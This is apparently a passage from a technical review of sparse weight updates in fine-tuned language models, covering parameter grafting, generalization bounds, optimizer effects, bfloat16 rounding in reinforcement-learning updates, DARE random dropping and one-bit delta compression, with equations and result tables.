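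| Accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned | Graft, 0.01% | Graft, 0.05% | LoRA, 0.05% | LoRA, 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, same task | 88.0 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| QNLI to MNLI | 65.7 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 57.2 | 64.2 |
| QNLI to SNLI | 62.1 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 68.5 |
| MPQA, same task | 88.9 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| MPQA to Yelp | 74.2 | 83.7 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| MPQA to SST-2 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 83.1 | 64.7 | 79.6 |

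The largest gain was 18 points, on SNLI, where the fine-tuned model was only 12 points above chance (about 50%) and the graft was 30 points above it. The other gains were 6 to 10 points. When the shift was small, as from SST-2 to IMDb film reviews or from MNLI to SNLI, the fine-tuned model already did well and grafting added little or nothing.

### A purer skill or a less overfitted model?

Panigrahi and colleagues think sparse grafts capture the "core" of a skill and leave out quirks of the training dataset. A simpler explanation is that any smaller change to the pretrained weights leads to less overfitting, and that the choice of parameters matters only because it keeps accuracy on the original task high.

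The number of changed parameters can't be the whole explanation. LoRA at 0.05% has an average calibration error of 7.3 points over SST-2, AG News, QNLI and QQP, compared with 2.7 for grafts of that size and 8.6 for full fine-tuning. Adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into the network, range from 7.7 to 9.8. Both methods also transfer worse than grafts on average, although LoRA at 0.4% matches the smallest graft on Yelp. When Panigrahi and colleagues chose the parameters for a 0.01% graft by Fisher information, its calibration error on SST-2 was 8.5, which is worse than full fine-tuning on that task.

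But training few parameters does not guarantee a small change in the model's behaviour. LoRA can change every entry of a matrix, and training can fit its few parameters closely to the data. Panigrahi and colleagues also used a different optimizer, AdamW, for LoRA and the adapters, with the settings from the papers that introduced those methods. They acknowledge that the difference in optimizer could explain part of the gap.

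Weight interpolation is a better test of the simpler explanation, because it shrinks the whole update without choosing any parameters:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

This interpolation method is known as WiSE-FT. In the inference comparison, its best balance was 80.5% on the original task and 79.6% on the new one, compared with 84.2% and 80.0% for the graft. Judging by the graft's numbers, this appears to be the transfer from QNLI to SNLI. If so, interpolation alone raises SNLI accuracy from 62.1% to 79.6%, nearly as much as grafting does. Choosing which parameters to graft then mainly preserves another 3.7 points on QNLI. In the sentiment comparison, interpolation gave the better trade-off, but shrinking the graft's update made the graft competitive again.

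Two other results fit the overfitting explanation. The transfer gap between the fine-tuned model and the graft widened with more training data. Transfer also gradually worsened as the region grew, from an average of 80.1% with 0.01% of parameters kept to 76.7% with 1% and 69.9% with the full update. Retraining the same parameters from scratch kept most of the calibration benefit but lost much of the transfer to SNLI, so the choice of region alone does not explain all of the graft's benefits.

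Panigrahi and colleagues also followed the region through training. They picked a checkpoint where training and test accuracy began to diverge, learned a region that reproduced that checkpoint's labels, and grafted the region's values from every other checkpoint. The graft's accuracy rose along with the full model's and levelled off earlier. They conclude that the model learns the core skill first. If so, the two explanations are hard to separate, because a model stopped early would have the core skill and also be less overfitted. Separating them would require comparing a graft with a fully fine-tuned model stopped early at the same accuracy on the original task. Until someone does that, the transfer results are good evidence that grafting removes overfitting but weak evidence that it isolates a purer skill.

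### A bound on the gap between training and test loss

Panigrahi and colleagues also argue mathematically that a sparse change should overfit less. Classical theory bounds how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data by counting the models that training could have produced. With few candidates and many examples, it is unlikely that any candidate fits the examples well by luck.

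Suppose training can change only $s$ parameters, and each can take one of $q$ values. There are then $q^s$ possible models for a given region. If different training samples could lead to $\Theta_n$ different regions, there are at most $\Theta_n q^s$ models in total. For any single model, the probability of a misleading sample shrinks exponentially with the number of examples $n$. Adding up these probabilities over all the models gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

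$$\big|\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{s\log q + \log \Theta_n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

This bound holds for every candidate model at once and assumes a loss between 0 and 1. Panigrahi and colleagues argue that $\log \Theta_n$ is small because regions learned from different samples of the same task overlap heavily, though they give no figure for the overlap. If $\log \Theta_n$ is small, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{s/n}$.

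The full theorem compares a model retrained inside the region with the best possible model. Their test losses differ by at most twice the bound above, plus a small rounding term, plus any loss that arises because those $s$ parameters may not be able to solve the task perfectly. A larger region reduces this last loss but loosens the bound. Applying the theorem to a graft without retraining also requires assuming that the graft's training loss is almost as low as retraining could make it.

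The bound is too loose to be useful for these experiments. QNLI with 4,096 examples per class has $n = 8{,}192$, and a 32-bit number can take $2^{32}$ values, so 8,500 parameters give a bound of about 4.8 even if the other two terms are ignored. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot either. The same formula gives a bound 100 times larger, about 480, for all 85 million parameters, but reducing the graft's bound to 0.1 would still take about 19 million examples. The measured gap is better evidence. It is about 1% for the graft, compared with 12 points of accuracy for full fine-tuning on QNLI.

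### Where the chosen parameters sit

Panigrahi and colleagues found that the chosen parameters are mostly in the middle layers, except on AG News. Most are attention value, first feed-forward or LayerNorm parameters. The LayerNorm parameters are spread evenly over the layers for every task, while the other two types come from different layers depending on the task.

The concentration in these three types is weaker than it sounds. Based on RoBERTa-base's dimensions, the first feed-forward layers have about 28 million weights and the value matrices about 7 million. Together with LayerNorm, they make up 42% of the parameters in the 12 layers, so a random region would have about two fifths of its parameters in these types.

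He and colleagues also found that different tasks use different layers, and that the earliest layers rarely contribute. They claim that most of the regions concentrate in LayerNorm, and extend this claim to GPT2-XL and the image model. But it can't be true by parameter count, since LayerNorm can make up at most about 4% of a 1% region in RoBERTa-base.

The confusion comes from the percentages in their charts, which the caption describes as the proportion of localized parameters in each component. That could mean a share of the region or a share of the component. Zhao (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, later settled the question in slides for a talk, *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, by defining the percentage as the share of each module's parameters that the mask selects. Suppose a mask selects half of the LayerNorm parameters and 1% of the feed-forward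 weights. The chart would show a much taller bar for LayerNorm than for the feed-forward blocks, but the region would contain about 18,000 LayerNorm parameters and 570,000 feed-forward weights.

A LayerNorm parameter is much more likely than a typical weight to enter the region, but most of the region lies elsewhere. He et al. suggest that LayerNorm has to adjust because the fine-tuning data is distributed differently from the pretraining data. LayerNorm parameters may also be selected more often because the mask search tends to select parameters with a large effect on the loss. One LayerNorm gain rescales a coordinate of every token's vector, so the loss is probably more sensitive to it than to a single entry in a large matrix.

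Much of the evidence on where skills are located in larger models is about how far the weights moved, which is a poor guide to which changes a task needs. Sun and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed feed-forward weights more on average than attention weights in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They take this to support the view that instruction-following depends on sparse sets of neurons, but a larger average change does not show sparsity. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that weight changes were only moderately heavy-tailed across channels (groups of weights). Some channels moved much more than others, but the weight changes were less uneven than the activation changes.

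The precision at which a model stores its weights can also determine where the change appears. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) measured the change in two 120-billion-parameter models after rounding to the format each model runs in. In the 16-bit model, 43% of the change (by squared size) was in the shared experts, which are feed-forward blocks, and more than half was in the last third of the network. The other model stores its shared experts in 4 bits, and the update was too small to change any of those rounded values. The two models still improved by similar amounts on held-out tests of the trained behaviour, although their gains on other benchmarks differed.

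## How the optimizer and the training signal decide whether the change is sparse

Panigrahi and colleagues found that the 8,500-parameter grafts worked in single-task models trained with SGD but not in those trained with AdamW, although the two optimizers reach similar accuracy once the embedding table is frozen. Whether a tiny sufficient region exists therefore depends partly on the training method.

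### How each optimizer spreads the change

Write $g_i$ for the slope of the loss in parameter $i$ and $\eta$ for the learning rate. SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its slope:

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, g_i$$

AdamW divides by a running estimate of how large that parameter's slope usually is:

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\varepsilon}$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of recent slopes, $v_i$ is a running average of their squares, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If a parameter's slope stays the same, $m_i/\sqrt{v_i}$ is close to 1 or −1, so the parameter moves by about $\eta$ per step however small its slope is.

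For example, suppose a network has one important parameter with a slope of 0.1 and 1,000 minor ones with slopes of 0.0001. To a first approximation, a parameter lowers the loss by its slope times the distance it moves:

| | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the important parameter | 0.1η | η |
| Movement of each minor parameter | 0.0001η | η |
| Loss reduction from the important parameter | 0.01η | 0.1η |
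| Loss reduction from all 1,000 minor parameters | 0.00001η | 0.1η |

Grafting only the important parameter keeps 99.9% of the improvement under SGD but only half of it under AdamW. The numbers are invented, and real slopes change during training, but the example illustrates why AdamW could reach the same accuracy through changes that a small mask can't capture.

### AdamW and the missing grafts

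Panigrahi and colleagues compared the optimizers on SST-2 and QNLI in 2023, using RoBERTa-base. On both tasks, adding a penalty on parameter movement during AdamW fine-tuning brought the missing sparse grafts back:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + 0.001\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{pre}}\|_1$$

The L1 norm here is the total distance the parameters have moved. Penalizing it pulls every moved parameter back towards its pretrained value with the same strength, 0.001, however far the parameter has moved. In the example, the minor parameters' slopes of 0.0001 are too small to overcome this pull, so only the important parameter moves far.

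Failing to find a sparse graft doesn't show that none exists. The mask search starts from the parameters that moved most, but with AdamW, how far a parameter moved is a poor guide to its importance, so the search may have started from the wrong parameters. AdamW also doesn't always prevent sparse grafts, since models that Panigrahi and colleagues trained with it on eight tasks at once had them without the penalty.

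The 1% grafts from He and colleagues recover about 99% of the fine-tuned accuracy, which doesn't conflict with the AdamW finding. If their models were trained with SGD, that finding doesn't apply. If they were trained with AdamW, an improvement too spread out for 8,500 parameters could still fit into 850,000. Their own L1 penalty doesn't change this, because it applies to the mask after fine-tuning and doesn't affect how far the weights moved.

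### Reinforcement learning seems to change few parameters

The training signal, as well as the optimizer, affects whether the change is sparse. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce answers that usually come from people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), it typically writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

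In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL. They counted a parameter as unchanged if its stored value moved by at most 0.00001. RL changed 4–32% of the parameters in their main comparison (they summarize this as 5–30%), while supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94%. About 8,000 steps of RL changed 14% of the parameters in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model.

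The comparison covers seven algorithms. PPO, GRPO and PRIME learn from answers that the model generates during training. DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers, so not everyone would call them RL. Nearly all layers and matrices changed to a similar extent. The update matrices also had over 99% of their maximum possible rank, so LoRA's thin matrices could not reproduce them exactly.

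Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed parameters was enough. They recorded which parameters had changed in a full run, returned to the starting model, and repeated the run with all other parameters frozen. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9 on five tests, against 40.3 for full training. With PRIME, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems was 72.2%, against 69.8% for full training.

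They also claim that this procedure produces nearly the same model as full training. The two models agreed to within 0.00001 on 94.0% of parameters for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and to within 0.0001 on all of them. But most of this agreement is automatic, because the parameters outside the subnetwork are frozen in one run and barely move in the other. If the DPO subnetwork contained about 19% of the parameters, as in the published Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the 6% that disagree are about a third of the subnetwork. The agreement to within 0.0001 is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely the starting model would match. The experiment is good evidence that the subnetwork can be trained to the same accuracy, but weaker evidence that training arrives at the same weights.

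Balashov's similarly titled preprint, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (July 2025), doesn't add independent support. It uses the same design and many of the same published models as Mukherjee and colleagues, and its scores for subnetwork training match theirs to the decimal on every test. It also reports that 76.0% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model were unchanged at a tolerance of 0.00001. Mukherjee and colleagues report 81.4% at that tolerance, and 76.0% only at a much stricter one.

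### The count depends on the tolerance

The models in the comparison store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two or three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. For weights smaller than about 0.002, the gap is below 0.00001, so a stored weight can change and still count as unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix gives the results for several tolerances. The table converts them to the share of parameters that changed:

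| Model | Algorithm | Changed by more than 0.00001 | Changed by more than 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 4.0% | 28.2% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| Mistral 7B (Math-Shepherd) | PPO | 19.2% | 47.6% |

The stricter tolerance hardly changes the result for DeepSeek Math, but it moves Eurus 7B's update from one of the sparsest to a fairly ordinary one. Across all the models in the appendix, 12–50% of the weights change, which is much less striking than 5–30%.

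Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, avoided the problem with a tolerance that scales with the weight, which in effect checks whether the stored bits are the same. They found that RL changed 8–64% of the parameters and supervised fine-tuning changed 81–99%. In two models trained on mathematics from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base, RL changed 32% and supervised fine-tuning changed 81%. RL updates are therefore still sparser than those from supervised fine-tuning, although they are denser than the first report suggested.

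Longer training also makes the update denser. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of changed parameters level off at about 20% during a PRIME run and suggested that further training would affect it less. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues describe as trained for over 3,000 steps, more than 60% of the parameters changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changed share keeps growing during PPO training in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters.

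### Rounding hides most small steps

A stored update can be sparse even when almost every parameter has a nonzero gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and an Adam optimizer. About 99% of the parameters had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored bfloat16 values did not change from one step to the next.

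Rounding explains the sparsity. Training usually keeps a precise 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 for computation. An update changes the rounded value right away only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so the weight has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to the next one. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes about 20 Adam steps in the same direction.

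The same pattern appears in a larger model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that 0.6% and 0.7% of a 30-billion-parameter model's bfloat16 values changed per step in two of its five RL settings. With a format that loses fewer small updates to rounding, 2.4% changed. These figures are per step, so they can't be compared with the share that changes over a whole run.

Two experiments support the rounding explanation for whole training runs. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates crossed the rounding threshold, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also report that *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that most of the sparsity disappeared when the weights were stored as 32-bit numbers, although task performance didn't improve.

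Rounding may also explain a difference from the grafting results. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL left almost all LayerNorm parameters unchanged, whereas grafting masks selected them unusually often. LayerNorm gains are typically much larger than the entries of a weight matrix, so they need larger updates before their stored values change. A gain of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its bfloat16 value changes, which would take nearly 4,000 steps in one direction at the learning rate of 0.0000005 used in the subnetwork experiments. The unchanged stored values are therefore poor evidence that adjusting these parameters wouldn't help in RL.

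### Why the movements stay small

Zhu and colleagues point out that rounding can't be the only cause, because small steps still add up in the 32-bit master copy. A weight that looks unchanged after thousands of steps must have moved very little in total. This doesn't explain why it happens more often in RL than in supervised fine-tuning.

One reason is that RL usually needs a low learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 0.000005. Another is that RL steps don't consistently point the same way. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues measured how well each new gradient (the list of all the slopes) aligned with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in RL. Steps in unrelated directions partly cancel out,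 so fewer weights would drift far enough to cross a rounding threshold.

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to produce, because the sparsity follows the data more closely than the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers changed about 9% of the parameters in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while DPO on unfamiliar data changed about 92% in Zephyr 7B. Two techniques that limit large updates made little difference, as 30% of the parameters changed with both and 31% with neither. But many of these comparisons use published models with different training settings, so differences in learning rate could account for part of the effect.

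Shenfeld and colleagues give a reason why training on a model's own answers should lead to smaller changes. RL shifts probability among answers the model already gives, while supervised data can pull the model towards answers it would almost never produce. They measured the change with KL divergence, which compares the output probabilities of two models. Among solutions that performed equally well on the new task, RL tended to find those with lower divergence from the starting model.

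Zhu and colleagues connect this to the weights with a bound. If a step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most $K$, then for small steps

$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to a weight change in any direction that the step can take. The bound limits the overall length of the step, but a short step can still be spread over every parameter. It explains sparsity only in combination with rounding.

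They also argue that the pretrained model's structure influences which weights change. RL changed fewer of the "principal" weights (the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix) than chance would predict, and more of the small weights. Rounding alone would produce some of this pattern, because a smaller update is enough to change a small weight. When they rotated some of the model's layers without changing its function, the overlap between the parameters changed in different runs fell to chance in those layers. But a rotation also changes which weights are small. Their evidence from whole matrices is harder to explain by rounding. RL left the matrices' main directions and singular values (the strengths of those directions) almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning altered them much more.

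Shenfeld and colleagues found no consistent relationship between update sparsity and forgetting. KL divergence on the new task, by contrast, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. These results count against Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that RL may preserve a model's earlier abilities better because it changes fewer parameters.

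### SGD makes the stored update sparser still

The contrast between SGD and AdamW reappears in RL, with much larger models than RoBERTa. In their 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with both optimizers and counted the parameters that changed by more than 0.00001:

| Model and training task | AdamW score | SGD score | Changed by AdamW | Changed by SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
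| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 69.5 | 70.0 | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 58.2 | 56.8 | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 41.8 | 50.5 | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, synthetic puzzles | 57.1 | 56.5 | 13.3% | 0.16% |

The scores are averages over several tests. SGD scored within 1.4 points of AdamW in three of the four rows and did much better on coding, although it needed a far higher learning rate. Small differences mean little because a single question on some of the tests is worth over three percentage points.

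To find out what makes AdamW's updates denser, Mukherjee and colleagues tested its two components separately on the mathematics task. SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale them, still changed only 0.01% of Qwen3-8B's parameters. RMSProp, which rescales without averaging, changed 13.5%. They conjecture that rescaling amplifies small updates, as in the example with 1,000 minor parameters, so that fewer are lost to rounding in the stored weights.

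The 0.01% figure matches the share of parameters kept in Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts, though in an 8-billion-parameter model it amounts to about 800,000 parameters. It also measures something different, because it counts the parameters that moved past a fixed tolerance, whereas the grafted region was selected because grafting it works.

### A sparse update or a sparse sufficient region

If two stored models differ in 25% of their parameters, copying those parameters from one to the other makes the two identical. The parameters changed by a sparse stored update are therefore always a sufficient region, but this doesn't show whether a much smaller part of them would have been enough. Even an update that changes every parameter can contain a tiny sufficient region, and finding it requires a mask search.

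The guarantee also fails if the count ignores some of the changes. Changes below a tolerance or the rounding threshold could each be negligible but still matter when millions of them are combined. Gao and Gao (2026) report such a case in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*. They trained a model on 64 logic puzzles about who is lying. After one AdamW step, the 32-bit version's accuracy had risen from 17% to 84%, while the version rounded to bfloat16 was still at 19% after three steps.

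In their runs with Qwen3-1.7B, rounding let only 0.4–0.5% of the weights change per step. In the puzzle experiment, the changes that survived rounding recovered almost none of the gain, which came from dense changes too small to register in the rounded weights. If a similar share of the weights changed there, the surviving part of the update was sparse. Such a large jump from one step may mean that the model learned something simple, like how to finish its answers, and the result comes from one recent preprint. The changes lost to rounding can also lower scores. In longer runs with ordinary rounding, the 32-bit master copy sometimes scored 12–50 points below its rounded version.

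For the SGD-trained Qwen3-8B, the direct test would be to graft only the 0.01% of parameters that changed by more than the tolerance onto the pretrained model. If the grafted model kept the mathematics gains, those parameters would form a sufficient region as sparse as RoBERTa's in a model almost a hundred times larger, and training would have produced it without a mask search.

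## Dropping most of the weight update at random

The grafts described so far used a search or a ranking to choose their parameters. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, chose at random instead. They deleted 90% of the entries in a weight update, multiplied the remaining entries by ten, and found that many fine-tuned language models still performed about as well as before. The method, called DARE for "drop and rescale", needs no data or training and can also be used to prepare models for merging.

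DARE drops each entry of the update with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$:

$$\theta_{\text{DARE}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \frac{1}{1-p}\,\gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

Each mask entry $\gamma_i$ is one with probability $1-p$, so the mask keeps about that share of the entries. With $p = 0.9$, each surviving weight ends up ten times as far from its pretrained value as fine-tuning moved it. The random grafts that failed on RoBERTa were not scaled up this way.

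### The average output stays the same

A neuron multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight and adds up the results. Write $c_j = \Delta w_j x_j$ for the amount that the update to weight $j$ adds to this sum, and let $k_j$ be 1 if that entry survives and 0 if it doesn't. The full update changes the neuron's output by $\sum_j c_j$. Since $k_j$ is 1 with probability $1-p$, the average change under DARE is the same:

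$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \frac{k_j}{1-p}\,c_j\Big] = \sum_j \frac{1-p}{1-p}\,c_j = \sum_j c_j$$

Yu and colleagues' proof covers only the average over many random draws, but a compressed model uses a single draw. In the toy sentiment classifier with $p = 0.9$, the average score on "Somehow fun, never dull" is 0.8, the same as the fine-tuned score. But 90% of draws delete the update to "never", which caused nearly all of the change in score, and only about 18% of draws classify the review correctly.

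### How far one draw strays from the average

The variance measures this spread. Each $k_j$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and the draws are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\text{Var} = \sum_j \frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2}\,c_j^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

Taking the square root and dividing by the intended change gives the relative error. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, as many do in a model with 7 billion parameters, and all the contributions are equal and have the same sign. The relative error is then $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ divided by 64:

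| Entries dropped | Kept share | Average survivors | Multiplier | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 410 | 10 | 5% |
| 99% | 1% | 41 | 100 | 16% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.4 | 10,000 | 156% |

When hundreds of a neuron's weight changes survive, the sampling errors mostly average out. When only 0.01% of changes are kept, about two thirds of such neurons get no update, and a neuron with one surviving change gets 2.4 times the intended update. Learned masks can work at this share because they choose parameters that matter and copy their fine-tuned values, which introduces no sampling error.

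DARE works best when the contributions are equal and have the same sign. If 60% of them push the output up and 40% push it down, most of the intended change cancels, but the noise from random dropping doesn't. The error relative to the intended change becomes five times as large, reaching 23% when 90% of the update is dropped and 78% when 99% is dropped.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved a bound of the same form in *DARE the Extreme*. With high probability, a neuron's error stays within a few multiples of the standard deviation given above. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) reports that the variance of activation errors scales with $p/(1-p)$, and compensates by using a lower drop rate for layers with more variable updates.

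### Results on GLUE and the Wizard models

Yu and colleagues tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding datasets. They also tested three families of fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: WizardLM for following instructions, WizardMath for mathematics and WizardCoder for programming. Most models lost little performance when DARE dropped 90% of the update, and some lost little even at 99%.

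Larger models could usually tolerate having more of the update dropped. With 99% dropped, WizardMath-70B still did well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed. The variance formula offers a partial explanation, since larger models have wider layers and so average over more contributions. But doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 only reduces the error in the table from 16% to 11%, which seems too little to explain why one model succeeds and another fails. One exception was WizardLM-70B, whose score for following instructions fell drastically with 90% dropped. Yu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the task needing a broader set of changes that depend on each other.

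The multiplier was essential. When 90% of WizardMath-7B's update was dropped and the rest rescaled, the model's internal representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original ones. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68, and dropping only 30–40% of an update noticeably hurt performance.

Rescaling is harmful, however, if the kept entries are not chosen at random. When Yu and colleagues kept the 30% of entries that had moved most in a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 46.7% on GSM8K. Multiplying those entries by 3.3 reduced the score to 0.4%. The most-moved entries probably already account for much more than 30% of the update's effect, so multiplying them by 3.3 makes the effect too large.

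Yu and colleagues also dropped whole weights instead of weight changes. Removing 10% of WizardMath-13B's weights cut its GSM8K score from 64.2% to 0.4%. They conclude that fine-tuning unlocks abilities that the pretrained model already has. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because removing pretrained weights can break the model's basic ability to use language, and it would then fail at mathematics whether its mathematical ability came from pretraining or fine-tuning.

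### Large updates break it

WizardCoder-Python-13B started from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on 500 billion more tokens of code-related data, so its weight update can be measured from either model. DARE works on the update from Code Llama, where most entries are below 0.0002. In the update from Llama 2, many entries exceed 0.01, and dropping just 10% of the entries lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4% to zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE suits updates whose entries stay within about 0.002, as is usual after fine-tuning, but not the changes of around 0.03 that continued pretraining can produce.

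The relative error alone doesn't explain this, because making every contribution ten times larger leaves it unchanged while the absolute error grows tenfold. A 16% error in a small correction barely affects a layer's output, but a 16% error in a very large change can dominate it.

Large updates can also occur without continued pretraining. Deng and colleagues tested a mathematics model with an average change of 0.017 per entry. Dropping 10% of the update with DARE lowered the model's GSM8K score from 64.5% to 51.0%, and dropping 30% lowered it to zero. Choosing entries by importance worked better here. The model still scored 54.5% with half the update removed by WANDA, a method that ranks entries by their size multiplied by the typical size of their input.

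### A smaller multiplier helps

Dividing by $1-p$ gets the average right but amplifies the noise. A smaller multiplier makes the average change too small but reduces the noise. Let $a$ be the share of the intended change that survives on average, and $r$ the relative error under ordinary DARE. The expected squared error, relative to the square of the intended change, is then

$$(1-a)^2 + a^2 r^2$$

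This is lowest when $a = 1/(1+r^2)$. For the neuron with 4,096 equal contributions and 99.99% dropped, the best multiplier produces only 29% of the change on average and leaves an error of 84%, compared with 100% if the pretrained neuron is left unchanged. No multiplier can therefore make random dropping accurate when so little of the update is kept.

At more moderate shares, the adjustment is very useful. Deng and colleagues searched for the best multiplier on held-out examples. With 99% dropped from BERT, it was about 30 on SST-2 instead of the standard 100, and about 56 on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Their results for other models include:

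| Model and test | Full update | DARE, 5% kept | Tuned, 5% kept | DARE, 1% kept | Tuned, 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, SST-2 | 92.1 | – | – | 51.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, CoLA | 62.1 | – | – | 7.7 | 53.6 |
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 54.9 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath-7B, GSM8K | 65.5 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| Abel-7B, GSM8K | 58.3 | 37.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, GSM8K | 42.0 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

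The scores are accuracies except for CoLA, which uses a correlation between predictions and labels. Tuning the multiplier keeps the RoBERTa models working but recovers only a third to two thirds of the mathematics models' accuracy at 1%. In most cases, tuning without labels, by choosing the multiplier that least changes the last layer's output on one batch of text, worked nearly as well.

Deng and colleagues' other repair is to add an L2 penalty during fine-tuning, which pulls each weight back towards its pretrained value more strongly the further it has moved. With it, RoBERTa kept 92.0% accuracy on SST-2 with 99% of the update dropped, compared with 51.8% without it. With a stronger penalty, BERT-type models could lose 99.9% of the update with only a minor drop in performance.

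Random dropping works better when the update consists of many small changes, because losing any one of them then matters little. The L1 penalty that restored sparse grafts under AdamW instead concentrates the update in a few parameters. Deng and colleagues also used an L1 penalty when they wanted to select entries by importance.

### One bit per entry, or a low-rank matrix

Random dropping deletes most entries but keeps the survivors' exact proportions. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, did almost the reverse. They kept the sign of every entry and replaced all the sizes in a matrix with one shared number:

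$$\hat\Delta = \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\Delta), \qquad \alpha = \text{average of } |\Delta_{ij}|$$

They then adjusted each $\alpha$ slightly so that the compressed model's outputs matched those of the fine-tuned model. The compressed update takes about a sixteenth of the memory of a 16-bit update. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) points out that, across the matrix, the large entries shrink by as much in total as the small ones grow.

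If the entries follow a bell curve, the error vector from one-bit storage is about 60% as long as the update vector. DARE's error vector at $p = 0.9$ is three times as long as the update vector. One-bit storage therefore distorts the weights much less for a similar saving in memory.

Liu and colleagues report minimal losses on Llama 2, Mistral and MPT models with up to 70 billion parameters, but compression sometimes loses a noticeable share of the improvement from fine-tuning. On GSM8K, Llama 2-7B scored 13.6%, its chat version 22.7% and the one-bit version 20.2%, so compression lost about a quarter of the improvement. On TruthfulQA, it lost about 6%.

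Low-rank approximation did worse in the same comparison. It stores the update as a pair of thin matrices like LoRA's, usually found with singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps the update's strongest directions. At rank 128, which takes about as much memory as storing one bit per entry of a 4,096-wide square matrix, the chat model scored at most 17.8% on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning spreads its updates over many directions, so a few directions can't capture them.

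*DeltaDQ* (2024) reports that random dropping within groups of weights compressed most updates more than tenfold, but that further dropping often reduced accuracy significantly. It therefore combines dropping with lower-precision storage of the remaining values instead of dropping more of them.

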